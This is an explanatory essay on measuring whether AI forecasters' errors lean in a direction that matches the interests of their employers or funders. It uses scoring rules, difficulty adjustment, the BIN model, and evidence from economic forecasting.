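# Scoring resolved AI forecasts by the forecaster's employer and funder

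## The question, and what each employer or funder might gain from a biased forecast

AI forecasting means putting numbers on future events in artificial intelligence, such as the score the best model will reach on a test, an AI company's revenue next year, or the chance that an AI system causes a deadly accident before a given date. Policymakers consult AI forecasters. Many of them work for frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), for research groups that depend on grants from philanthropists worried about AI, or for universities. Much of the philanthropic money comes from donors in effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with given resources. One large funder of this kind, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

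Each of these employers and funders could benefit more from some forecasts than from others, and people in the field say so about one another. In an interview for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business interest in making their models look extremely robust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping out of control, raises a similar concern about the philanthropists, whose community's assumptions about the nature and timing of the risk could shape what a monitoring body they fund looks for and how it frames its findings.

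Such charges are hard to settle by argument. A more promising approach is to collect forecasts on questions that have since been resolved, group them by who paid the forecaster, and see which groups' forecasts were wrong and in which direction.

### The terms, in a ski town

A forecast is a stated probability or number for a future event, such as a 70% chance that at least ten centimetres of snow will fall on a ski town this Saturday. Resolution means settling the question by a rule that everyone knew beforehand. Here, somebody reads the gauge at the lift station on Sunday morning, and the answer is yes or no. Affiliation means who, at the time of the forecast, employed the forecaster and who funded that employer or the forecaster's own work. A forecaster who works for the ski resort is affiliated with the resort. If a snow tyre company funds a university meteorologist's post, the meteorologist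 is affiliated with both the company and the university. A question class is the kind of outcome being forecast, such as snowfall or avalanches.

An alarm error is a forecast that made things look more dangerous than they proved to be, such as a 60% chance of an avalanche that never came. A reassurance error is one that made things look safer than they proved to be, such as a 5% chance of an avalanche that did come. Judging a forecaster, or a group of them, takes many errors, because even events correctly given a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

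The classes of AI forecast are capability, adoption and revenue, incident or harm, and policy. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post that grades dated predictions one by one, includes an alarm error in the incident class. One forecaster expected a serious AI incident in 2025, with billions in damage or hundreds of people dead, and the post graded this "likely false". It also records a capability forecast that was too high. The forecast was for a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, but the best score was 37.2%.

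The analysis has to treat the classes separately because the same people can err in different directions on each. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Averaging the three results would have hidden both the underestimate and the overestimate.

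Affiliation is hard to record accurately. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article on AI policy with seventeen authors and counts five with undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and a co-founder of Databricks. Recording all seventeen as university researchers would have misclassified those five. Lab staff are also scarce in expert samples. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in repeated rounds, lists 102 at universities and 9 at frontier AI companies. Its questions concern which risks deserve priority, so the answers cannot be scored.

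### Why use questions that have resolved

Nobody knows how dangerous AI will be, and informed estimates differ widely. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of high accuracy in earlier tournaments, put it at 0.38%. At least one of the two medians must be badly wrong, but the estimates alone don't show which, so someone who suspects the experts of inflating the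 danger has no correct figure to compare with the 3%.

A good record elsewhere would not resolve this, as a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, and G does too except that G never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes on the order of a trillion forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions).

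That figure depends heavily on F and G answering different questions, because most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck in which events each one drew. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels, and the same assumptions require roughly 80,000 questions. This is a good reason to compare groups only on questions that both answered. But 80,000 is still far too many for scoring tiny probabilities to be practical, since the 2022 tournament had 172 questions in all.

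Bias is much easier to detect in forecasts of events with a real chance of going either way. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if a community of election forecasters leaned towards incumbents, a few elections would expose it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, from October 2026, describes a study of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. It reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The researchers could detect that bias because the questions had resolved.

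Scoring only resolved forecasts can make the results less relevant. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly have a debatable bearing on the long run. As a partial remedy, they propose asking clusters of short-run questions about early warning signs, each with its own link to the long-run outcome and little overlap with the others. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a writer who discloses being a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that probability forecasts let outsiders track who is consistently right about AI progress.

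Resolved questions can show only whether a group's checkable forecasts about AI lean, and which way. A group that leans towards alarm on next year's incidents may well lean the same way on extinction, but that is an assumption, and the one available test doesn't support it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the first 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament and found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with a record of how well machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets each do. The same kind of data could be split by employer and funder instead.

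### What each group stands to gain

A frontier lab sells models and raises money on the expectation that its next models will be much better. Forecasts of fast progress and high revenue help it do both, and forecasts of harm make both harder. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep corporate labs from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could hurt a product's adoption or regulatory treatment.

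A safety group with philanthropic funding depends on donors who believe that powerful AI is coming soon and is dangerous. Stalled progress or a few years without incidents would weaken the case for the next grant. This can matter even if nobody distorts a forecast on purpose, because a group whose forecasts make the problem look small may find it harder to raise money and hire.

Academics' incentives are the hardest to classify. A professor's salary does not depend on whether AI moves fast or slowly, but a known sceptic gains when progress disappoints, and someone who studies the harms of AI gains attention when harms occur. Other academics receive funding from companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes technology companies as a major source of funding for research on the effects of their own products, and as the owners of the data that such research needs.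 *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers the branch of AI that deals with language, adds that universities also need computing power from industry. It cites a finding from nutrition science that studies with full industry funding were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with none. Funding may affect forecasts differently from published conclusions.

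The table shows which way these interests could push a forecast if nothing else influenced it. It is based on incentives, and the data may contradict it.

| Affiliation | Capability | Adoption and revenue | Incident or harm | Policy (will a binding rule pass?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Too high | Too high | Too low | Unclear: a low forecast calms investors, a high one rallies opponents of the rule |
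| Safety group with philanthropic funding | Too high | Too high, weakly | Too high | Unclear: a low forecast shows the need for more work, a high one shows that the work succeeds |
| University, no industry money | No general push; too low for a known sceptic | No general push; too low for a known sceptic | No general push; too high for a scholar of AI harms | No clear push |
| University, with industry money | As for a lab, more weakly | As for a lab, more weakly | As for a lab, more weakly | Unclear |

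The capability column has the same entry for labs and for safety groups, which is the main way this comparison can mislead. Hype at a lab and alarm at a safety group both produce forecasts of too much progress. In the ski town, the resort and a charity that raises money for avalanche rescue would both like people to expect heavy snow. If both forecast too much snow, we couldn't use those forecasts to distinguish a sales pitch from a warning. We would need their avalanche forecasts, where the resort would want a low number and the charity a high one.

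Some invented figures show how this would look for AI. Suppose four of ten capability questions resolve yes, and lab staff and safety staff both gave an average forecast of 55%. Both groups then have the same signed error (forecast minus outcome) of plus 15 points. Now suppose two of ten incident questions resolve yes. Lab staff gave an average forecast of 10%, so their error is minus 10 points, a reassurance error. Safety staff gave an average of 35%, so theirs is plus 15 points, an alarm error. An analyst should look for this pattern across the two classes of question, though in practice twenty questions would be far too few to trust.

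Many incident questions resolve on public reports, so a lab that keeps quiet about a failure can cause a question to resolve "no" when the true answer is "yes". That would make the lab's forecasters look more accurate, and the safety group more alarmist, than they were. Questions that resolve on court records suffer less from this. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* discusses the lawsuits against the chatbot company Character.ai over alleged encouragement of self-harm among teenagers. Those lawsuits are on the public record whatever the company publishes.

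### Incentives that run the other way

Every employer has more than one interest. A lab's own safety staff have more standing, and probably a larger budget, when their colleagues take the danger seriously. Chief executives may also profit from alarm. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports the investor Marc Andreessen's charge that some of them stand to make more money if regulation protects a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source rivals. Andreessen invests in AI, so he has a financial interest too. If he is right, the "too low" in the table's first row becomes "too high" for those executives, and their errors would look just like a safety group's. A comparison should therefore split lab employees by role where there are enough of them.

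Safety groups lose credibility when they raise false alarms. The AI Futures Project put its forecasts for 2025 on record in advance and then compared them with events. Doing this makes a group's false alarms visible, which gives it some reason to avoid them.

The incentive to slant a forecast also depends heavily on who will see it. A chief executive's prediction in an interview reaches investors, while one entry among hundreds in an expert panel reaches hardly anyone the forecaster needs to please. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also tie part of their panellists' pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest answers. Forecasts in such a panel are likely to be less slanted than public statements by people with the same employer.

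An employer's or funder's interest can also bias how confident a forecast is without biasing its direction. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* notes that a company may gain credibility from findings that sound more certain than they should, or protect itself with findings that sound less certain. In forecasts, this would show up as poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen, even if the errors in the two directions cancel out.

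The people who score forecasts also have funders. Open Philanthropy helped fund the panel that Murphy and colleagues run, and members of Founders Pledge funded the work of Karger and colleagues. Scorers have little room to distort outcomes when the resolution rule is fixed in advance. They have more room when choosing the questions, because including many questions about incidents that never happen will make any group that worries about incidents look bad.

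No published study appears to have scored resolved AI forecasts by the forecaster's employer or funder. In the closest work, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 2022 tournament by field of expertise. Murphy and colleagues compare the predictions of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff, but leave measuring each group's accuracy for later.

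## How to measure accuracy and direction of error for a group

Comparing groups requires at least two measures for each group, one of how far its forecasts were from the outcomes and one of whether they were too high or too low. The usual accuracy scores don't show whether each forecast was too high or too low. An average of the signed errors does show the overall direction, but it can be zero for a group that was badly wrong on every question, because high and low errors cancel out.

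### Scores for yes-or-no questions

Write f for the stated probability and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average, over all questions answered, of

(f − o)²

Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Perfect foresight scores 0. According to Metaculus's post on its own record, always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

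Averaging the size of each miss without squaring it rewards exaggeration, as *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance has an expected miss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if she says 70%, but only 0.30 if she says 100%. With squared misses, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. An improper one would give every forecaster a reason to exaggerate, on top of any reason that an employer supplies.

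The log score is another proper rule. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 80% for an event that happened scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Lower is again better. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) lists both rules as strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

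The Brier and log scores treat confident mistakes very differently. Suppose a serious AI incident happens after one lab employee gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a colleague who said 0% would score infinity. The difference matters here because forecasters often give incidents small probabilities. The Brier score barely separates people who thought harm unlikely from people who all but ruled it out, while under the log score one reckless forecast can outweigh hundreds of sensible ones. An analyst should probably report both scores and set a minimum probability before seeing the outcomes.

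### Signed error, and a worked example

Signed error, the average of f − o, is meaningful only if "yes" points the same way on every question in a class: more capability, more revenue, more harm, or a new binding rule. An analyst has to reverse a question such as "Will every model stay below 50% on this test until July?", so that a forecast of 30% becomes 70%. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, discuss this problem for geopolitical questions, where the order of the answers is often arbitrary. One remedy they describe is to let "yes" always mean a change from the status quo. Their own remedy is to reorder the answers at random many times and average the results. Random reordering works for measuring accuracy but not slant, because swapping "yes" and "no" reverses the sign of every error, so the average goes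 to zero.

Now take two invented questions. A capability question resolves yes, and an incident question resolves no. Three groups answered both.

| Group | Capability forecast (resolved yes) | Incident forecast (resolved no) | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Signed error, capability | Signed error, incident | Signed error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.075 |
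| Safety non-profit | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.36 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Academics | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 | −0.60 | +0.10 | −0.25 |

The lab staff's Brier score is the average of 0.2² and 0.05², or about 0.02. The non-profit's is the average of 0.3² and 0.3², or 0.09. The academics' is the average of 0.6² and 0.1², or about 0.19.

The last column is misleading on its own. The non-profit's forecast was 30 points too low on the capability question and 30 points too high on the incident question (an alarm error), so its pooled signed error is zero and it looks like the only group without a slant. Scorers therefore have to report signed error separately for each question class.

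Two questions are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to prove anything. Any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't, so the outcomes alone determined every plus and minus sign in the two class columns. A slant can only show up over many questions of one class, where the misses of an unslanted group tend to cancel. Detecting a difference in accuracy also takes many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calculates that if two forecasters typically differ by 10 points, the gap in their Brier scores over 100 questions has to exceed about 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

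### Accurate and slanted, or unslanted and inaccurate

The relation between the two measures is exact. Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, starts from this identity:

Brier score = variance of the errors + (mean signed error)²

Suppose two groups answer the same ten incident questions, and four of the incidents happen. Group A gave 95% to each of the four that happened and 20% to each of the six that didn't. Its Brier score is 0.025, which is excellent, but its mean signed error is +10 points, so its forecasts were too high on average. Group B gave 40% to everything. Its mean signed error is zero, but its Brier score is 0.24, about ten times A's, because its forecasts don't distinguish the incidents that happened from those that didn't.

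The slant adds only 0.10² = 0.01 to group A's score, though a slant of ten points could matter a great deal to a minister deciding whether a risk is 20% or 30%. Merkle and Hartman warn that this term will often be close to zero because it is squared. A ranking by Brier score alone could easily miss the slant that people suspect in forecasts from labs and safety groups.

A different split of the Brier score shows what else can go wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published it in 1973:

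Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

"Resolution" here measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Merkle and Hartman call it discrimination, which avoids confusion with settling a question.

Suppose group C answered the same ten questions. It gave an 80% chance to five of the events, three of which happened, and a 20% chance to the other five, one of which happened.

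- **Uncertainty** depends only on the outcomes. Four events in ten happened, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. This is also the score of someone who gives 40% every time.
- **Discrimination** compares how often events happened at each stated probability with the overall 40%. The rates were 60% and 20%, each for half the questions, so it is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0.2² = 0.04.
- **Calibration error** compares those rates with what the group said. It said 80% where the rate was 60%, and 20% where the rate was 20%, so the error is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0 = 0.02.

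The total is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. Group C did slightly better than someone who knew only the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this as the test of a useful forecast, which means discrimination must exceed calibration error. The log score splits into the same three parts, with different formulas.

Calibration error is also squared, so it would be 0.02 whether the group had said 80% or 40% where the truth was 60%. It shows that the stated probabilities were off, but not whether they were too high or too low.

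Merkle and Hartman applied the split to four forecasting systems that had answered the same 76 questions in a geopolitical tournament. The system with the best discrimination had the worst calibration and the worst overall score. But the split depends on how forecasts are sorted into bins. Narrowing the bins from 10 points to 5 changed both terms by about 0.02, roughly the difference in discrimination between the top two systems. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* notes that the exact form of the terms is still disputed after half a century. With a few dozen AI questions per group, small differences in calibration error deserve little weight.

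### Numeric questions

Many AI forecasting questions have a numerical answer, such as a company's revenue next year. Forecasters usually answer them with quantiles. A 90th percentile of $25 billion means the forecaster sees a 10% chance that revenue will be above $25 billion.

The quantile score, also known as pinball loss, penalizes the distance between the stated quantile and the outcome, at a rate that depends on the side of the miss. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for each billion by which revenue exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each billion by which it falls short. If the forecast is $25 billion, revenue of $30 billion gives a score of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and revenue of $20 billion gives 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The penalty is larger when revenue exceeds the forecast because that should happen only one time in ten with a good 90th percentile. For quantile level q, forecast x and outcome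 y, the score is q(y − x) if y is above x and (1 − q)(x − y) if it is below.

A pair of quantiles makes an interval. If the 10th percentile is $15 billion and the 90th is $25 billion, the forecaster has given an 80% interval. The interval score adds its width to a penalty for missing:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

where α is the chance that the forecaster left outside the interval, here 0.2. Revenue of $30 billion gives 10 + 10 × 5 = 60. Revenue of $22 billion gives just 10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) combines several such intervals into a weighted average that is still a proper score. Where forecasters supply a whole probability curve, as on Metaculus, the continuous ranked probability score does a similar job. It averages the Brier scores of every yes-or-no question of the form "Will the number be below x?"

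Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. For 80% intervals, it should be near 80%. Coverage should never be the only measure because, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) observes, an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage but provides no information.

Coverage also doesn't show the direction of error. Suppose a group gives 80% intervals on 50 revenue questions and 40 outcomes land inside, so its coverage is exactly 80%. If all ten misses lie above the top of the interval, where only five should, the group's forecasts tend to be too low. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends checking the upper and lower quantiles separately, which would reveal this.

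If errors are measured in dollars, a $5 billion miss on a large lab would outweigh every miss on a start-up. *QuantSightBench* takes logarithms of forecasts and outcomes before scoring, which also works for signed error. A median forecast of $20 billion against an outcome of $30 billion gives ln 20 − ln 30 = −0.41, and so does $20 million against $30 million. Logarithms won't work where the outcome can be zero, as with a count of deaths from AI accidents.

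### When groups answer different questions

Everything so far assumes that the groups answered the same questions. On most platforms people choose what to answer, and that choice can affect their scores more than skill does. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on a question whose true probability is 50%, and less than 0.05 on one whose true probability is 5%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves how forecasters can exploit this. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 can expect to improve it only by answering questions with a probability below 10% or above 90%, so she scores better if she skips the rest, even when she knows their exact probabilities.

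*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that, among forecasts by seven AI models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5%. People probably differ more than those models did, but comparing the groups' raw scores would still be worthless if lab staff had answered mostly capability questions and safety staff mostly incident questions.

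Keeping only the shared questions avoids this, but it can throw away most of the data. Filling in missing forecasts can distort a study of slant. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests AI models on forecasting, enters 0.5 when a model fails to answer certain questions. This is reasonable for models that have to answer everything, but it would give a lab employee who skipped an incident question an alarm error of 50 points whenever the incident didn't happen.

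Other methods estimate how hard each question was and subtract that from each forecaster's score. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of everyone who answered the question. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) also divides by the spread of the scores, so that every question has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The drawback of dividing is that a question on which everybody said 2% or 3% counts as much as one that split the groups. Subtracting the average only works if similar people answered each question. If many superforecasters answered one question, their good scores would make it look easy.

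ForecastBench now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty

For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score. But across 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the market's full score therefore favours forecasters who answered harder questions. If safety researchers chose harder questions than lab staff, they would look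 more skilled than they were.

### Forecasts made on the same date

Later forecasts are easier. Lab staff who predict a year-end benchmark score in November have seen ten months of results that were unavailable to academics who answered in January. Even short delays matter. Dominus compared prices ten days apart on 3,175 market questions, and the later prices were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084.

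Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, use each person's most recent forecast as of 30 days before the question resolved. For AI incidents, this makes the snapshot date depend on the outcome. If an incident in March resolves the question, the snapshot is from February, but if no incident happens, the question stays open until the end of December and the snapshot comes after eleven months without one. Using a calendar date chosen beforehand avoids this problem.

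As an alternative where people forecast at irregular times, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) takes the median of the 11 forecasts that other people made just before each forecast, and subtracts that median's Brier score from the forecast's own. This adjusts for both timing and difficulty, because the crowd faced the same question with nearly the same news. But it would also hide a slant that the whole crowd shares.

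### A regression with terms for forecaster and question

A regression can estimate skill and difficulty at the same time. For forecaster i and question j:

score = overall average + term for forecaster i + term for question j + remainder

This is a two-way fixed effects model. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) uses it for the ForecastBench questions that have no market price.

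In a small example, a lab employee answers only question 1 and scores 0.04, while an academic answers only question 2 and scores 0.20. The academic's raw score is five times worse. But a third person answers both questions and scores 0.05 on question 1 and 0.25 on question 2, so question 2 seems to be harder by 0.20. The lab employee beats the third person by 0.01 and the academic beats them by 0.05, so after adjusting for difficulty, the academic is ahead by 0.04.

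The result depends entirely on the third person. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their benchmark, where the model GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common and could be compared only through other models. If few forecasters link the labs' questions to the safety groups' questions, the regression will still produce a number, but not a very reliable one. *An IRT forecasting model* uses a related approach from educational testing, where examiners estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam items together.

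To study affiliation, the analyst adds a term for each group, separately for each question class. If every forecaster also has a freely estimated term, those individual terms absorb any group differences among forecasters who never change employer. The usual solution is to treat the forecasters' terms as random draws around their group's average. This also prevents one prolific lab employee from dominating the estimate for all lab staff.

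When the score is signed error, the regression can't show which group was wrong, because its question terms make it compare groups within each question, where the outcome cancels out. In the worked example, lab staff gave the incident 5% and the non-profit gave it 30%. Their signed errors are +5 and +30 points if the incident doesn't happen, and −95 and −70 if it does. The difference is 25 points either way, and that is what the regression recovers. It would show that safety staff expect more harm than lab staff, which is already clear from the forecasts before any question resolves. To find out which group was wrong, the analyst needs each group's own signed error, by class, on the questions they share. The number of questions limits how precise that figure can be, and recruiting more forecasters won't help much.

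### Bias, information and noise

If lab staff have better Brier scores than academics, the reason may be that they have seen unreleased results, that they are more careful with numbers, or that the academics are biased. The BIN model of Satopää and colleagues is meant to separate these explanations by splitting a gap in accuracy into bias, information and noise.

In their example, someone tosses two fair coins, and forecasters give the probability that both land heads. Without further knowledge, the right answer is 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.19.

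- A forecaster with **information** sees the first coin. She says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her average is still 25%, and her expected score improves to 0.125.
- A forecaster with **bias** thinks each coin lands heads 60% of the time, so he says 36%. His expected score is 0.20.
- A forecaster with **noise** sees some unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first one. She too says 50% or 0%, with an average of 25%, but her answers have nothing to do with the outcome. Her expected score is 0.25.

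The biased forecaster is always 11 points too high and loses hardly any accuracy. The noisy one has no lean and does much worse.

The full model works on a scale without limits at 0 and 1. For each question there is a hidden quantity Z\*, the sum of all the evidence, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Then:

- bias μ = average of Z − average of Z\*
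- information γ = covariance of Z and Z\*, from 0 (knows nothing) to 1 (knows everything)
- noise δ = variance of Z − γ

The forecaster states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Fitting the model jointly to two groups' forecasts and the outcomes gives estimates of μ, γ and δ for each group. Replacing one group's values with the other's, one at a time, shows how much each parameter contributes to the gap in Brier scores. The order of replacement affects the result, so the method averages over all six orders.

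"Bias, Information, Noise: The BIN Model of Forecasting" applies its model to the Good Judgment Project, a team in a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. On the same 140 questions, untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters 0.08 (lower is better). By the model's estimate, the superforecasters' lower noise, or random scatter, would cut the untrained group's expected score by 23.5%, their lower bias by 15.0% and their better information by 8.1%. Training meant to reduce bias improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise.

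Only the bias term is relevant to the claim that employers and funders slant forecasts. Some evidence suggests that incentives can affect it. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters briefly became more biased than ordinary teams because their probabilities of change fell too low. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters were gambling on extreme answers to finish first. However, the model can't be used to tell whether such a shift is deliberate, because a sincere mistake would move the average in the same way.

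Satopää and colleagues compare the absolute size of each group's bias. A study of affiliation would need to keep the sign as well. Without it, a lab with a bias of −0.3 on incidents and a safety group with a bias of +0.3 would count as equally biased, which is true of the size but omits the more important finding that they err in opposite directions.

The model also corrects a serious fault in plain signed error on rare events. A probability of 5% has far more room to move up than down, so noise raises the average forecast. For incidents that happen 5% of the time, the model's formulas imply that an unbiased group with a noise level of 1, about what untrained individuals showed, will give an average forecast of about 12%. An unbiased group with the superforecasters' noise level of 0.28 would average about 7%. The noisier group would seem more alarmist even though neither group is biased.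 If safety staff show a signed error of +7 points on rare incidents, analysts should rule out noise before calling them alarmist.

Noise also affects whether to score individual forecasts or group averages. If two colleagues give 90% and 50% to an event that happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.13, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Scoring group averages would therefore favor whichever group has more members, and academics usually outnumber lab staff. Scoring each person's forecasts first and then averaging the scores avoids this. Mean signed error in the example is −30 percentage points with either method.

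The BIN model needs a lot of data. Satopää and colleagues had between 87 and 191 questions for each comparison. In their simulations with 100 questions, the typical error in an estimate stayed below 0.14, and usually below 0.05, which is small enough to detect biases of the size they found. Few AI tournaments have 100 resolved questions in one class. The model also treats the members of a group as interchangeable, which is doubtful for a lab that employs both salespeople and safety researchers. It also assumes that questions are largely independent. The tournament they studied roughly satisfied this because its questions ranged across bond yields, wars and epidemics, but one burst of AI progress can settle many capability questions at once.

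## What scoring by employer or sponsor has found in economics, finance and polling

Economists, stock analysts and pollsters publish thousands of predictions under their own names, and most of the outcomes are known within a year or two. Researchers have therefore grouped these predictions by who paid for them and compared each group with what happened. Stock analysts' and campaign pollsters' predictions clearly favored the interests of whoever paid them. Among forecasters of economic growth, the type of employer affected how unusual a forecast was but hardly affected its direction.

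### Economic growth, and the value of standing out

*Blue Chip Economic Indicators* is an American newsletter that collects monthly forecasts from banks, manufacturers, consultancies and others, and averages them into a consensus. Of 38 firms with long records, only one was more accurate than the consensus from 1977 to 1995. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore copy the consensus, yet many depart from it year after year. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) attributes this to the market for forecasts. Clients who rely heavily on forecasts look at a forecaster's whole record, while occasional clients go to whoever did best last time. The press also names the winners and rarely mentions the losers.

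This can make forecasts differ even when every forecaster believes the same thing. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 5% chance each of being 0% or 4%. Those who get it right share publicity worth $1 million. If all 100 say 2%, each can expect 0.5 × $1 million ÷ 100 = $5,000. Anyone who switches to 4% has only a 5% chance of being right but would not have to share, so the expected reward is $50,000. Forecasters keep switching until every forecast has the same expected reward of $10,000, which happens when 50 say 2%, 20 say 1%, 20 say 3%, 5 say 0% and 5 say 4%. The spread of forecasts then matches the probabilities they all agree on, so the forecasters appear to disagree when they don't.

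Employers who use the forecasts for their own planning lose money when they are wrong. In the model, that cost grows with the square of the error, and the number of forecasters who choose a given value is

number = P × f / (k + r × d²)

where P is the value of the publicity, f is the probability of that value, d is its distance from the expected outcome, and r is how much the employer cares about accuracy relative to publicity. The constant k makes the numbers add up to the total. If r is $2,000 in the example, about 57 people say 2% and only about 3 choose each extreme. As r grows, everyone moves towards 2%.

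In the model, forecasters who depend on publicity stray furthest from the consensus, but in both directions, so their average signed error should be near zero.

Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of the next year's growth in US output, taken from the newsletter's December issues from 1976 to 1995. With its editor's help, they sorted the 129 firms into six types. They expected industrial corporations to stay closest to the consensus, because corporations use forecasts mainly for internal planning, and independent forecasters to stray furthest, because they use forecasts to promote themselves.

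| Type of employer | Firms | Average distance from consensus, in percentage points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 18 | 0.37 |
| Banks | 30 | 0.41 |
| Econometric modellers | 12 | 0.43 |
| Other (publications, government agencies, insurers and so on) | 17 | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 14 | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 38 | 0.82 |

The independents also had the largest errors when Laster and colleagues compared forecasts with the first official growth figure. In five of the six groups, forecasts above and below the consensus nearly cancelled out, with an average difference of under 0.1 points that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The exception was the mixed "other" group, because of the financial publications in it. Type of employer explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether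 they were above or below it.

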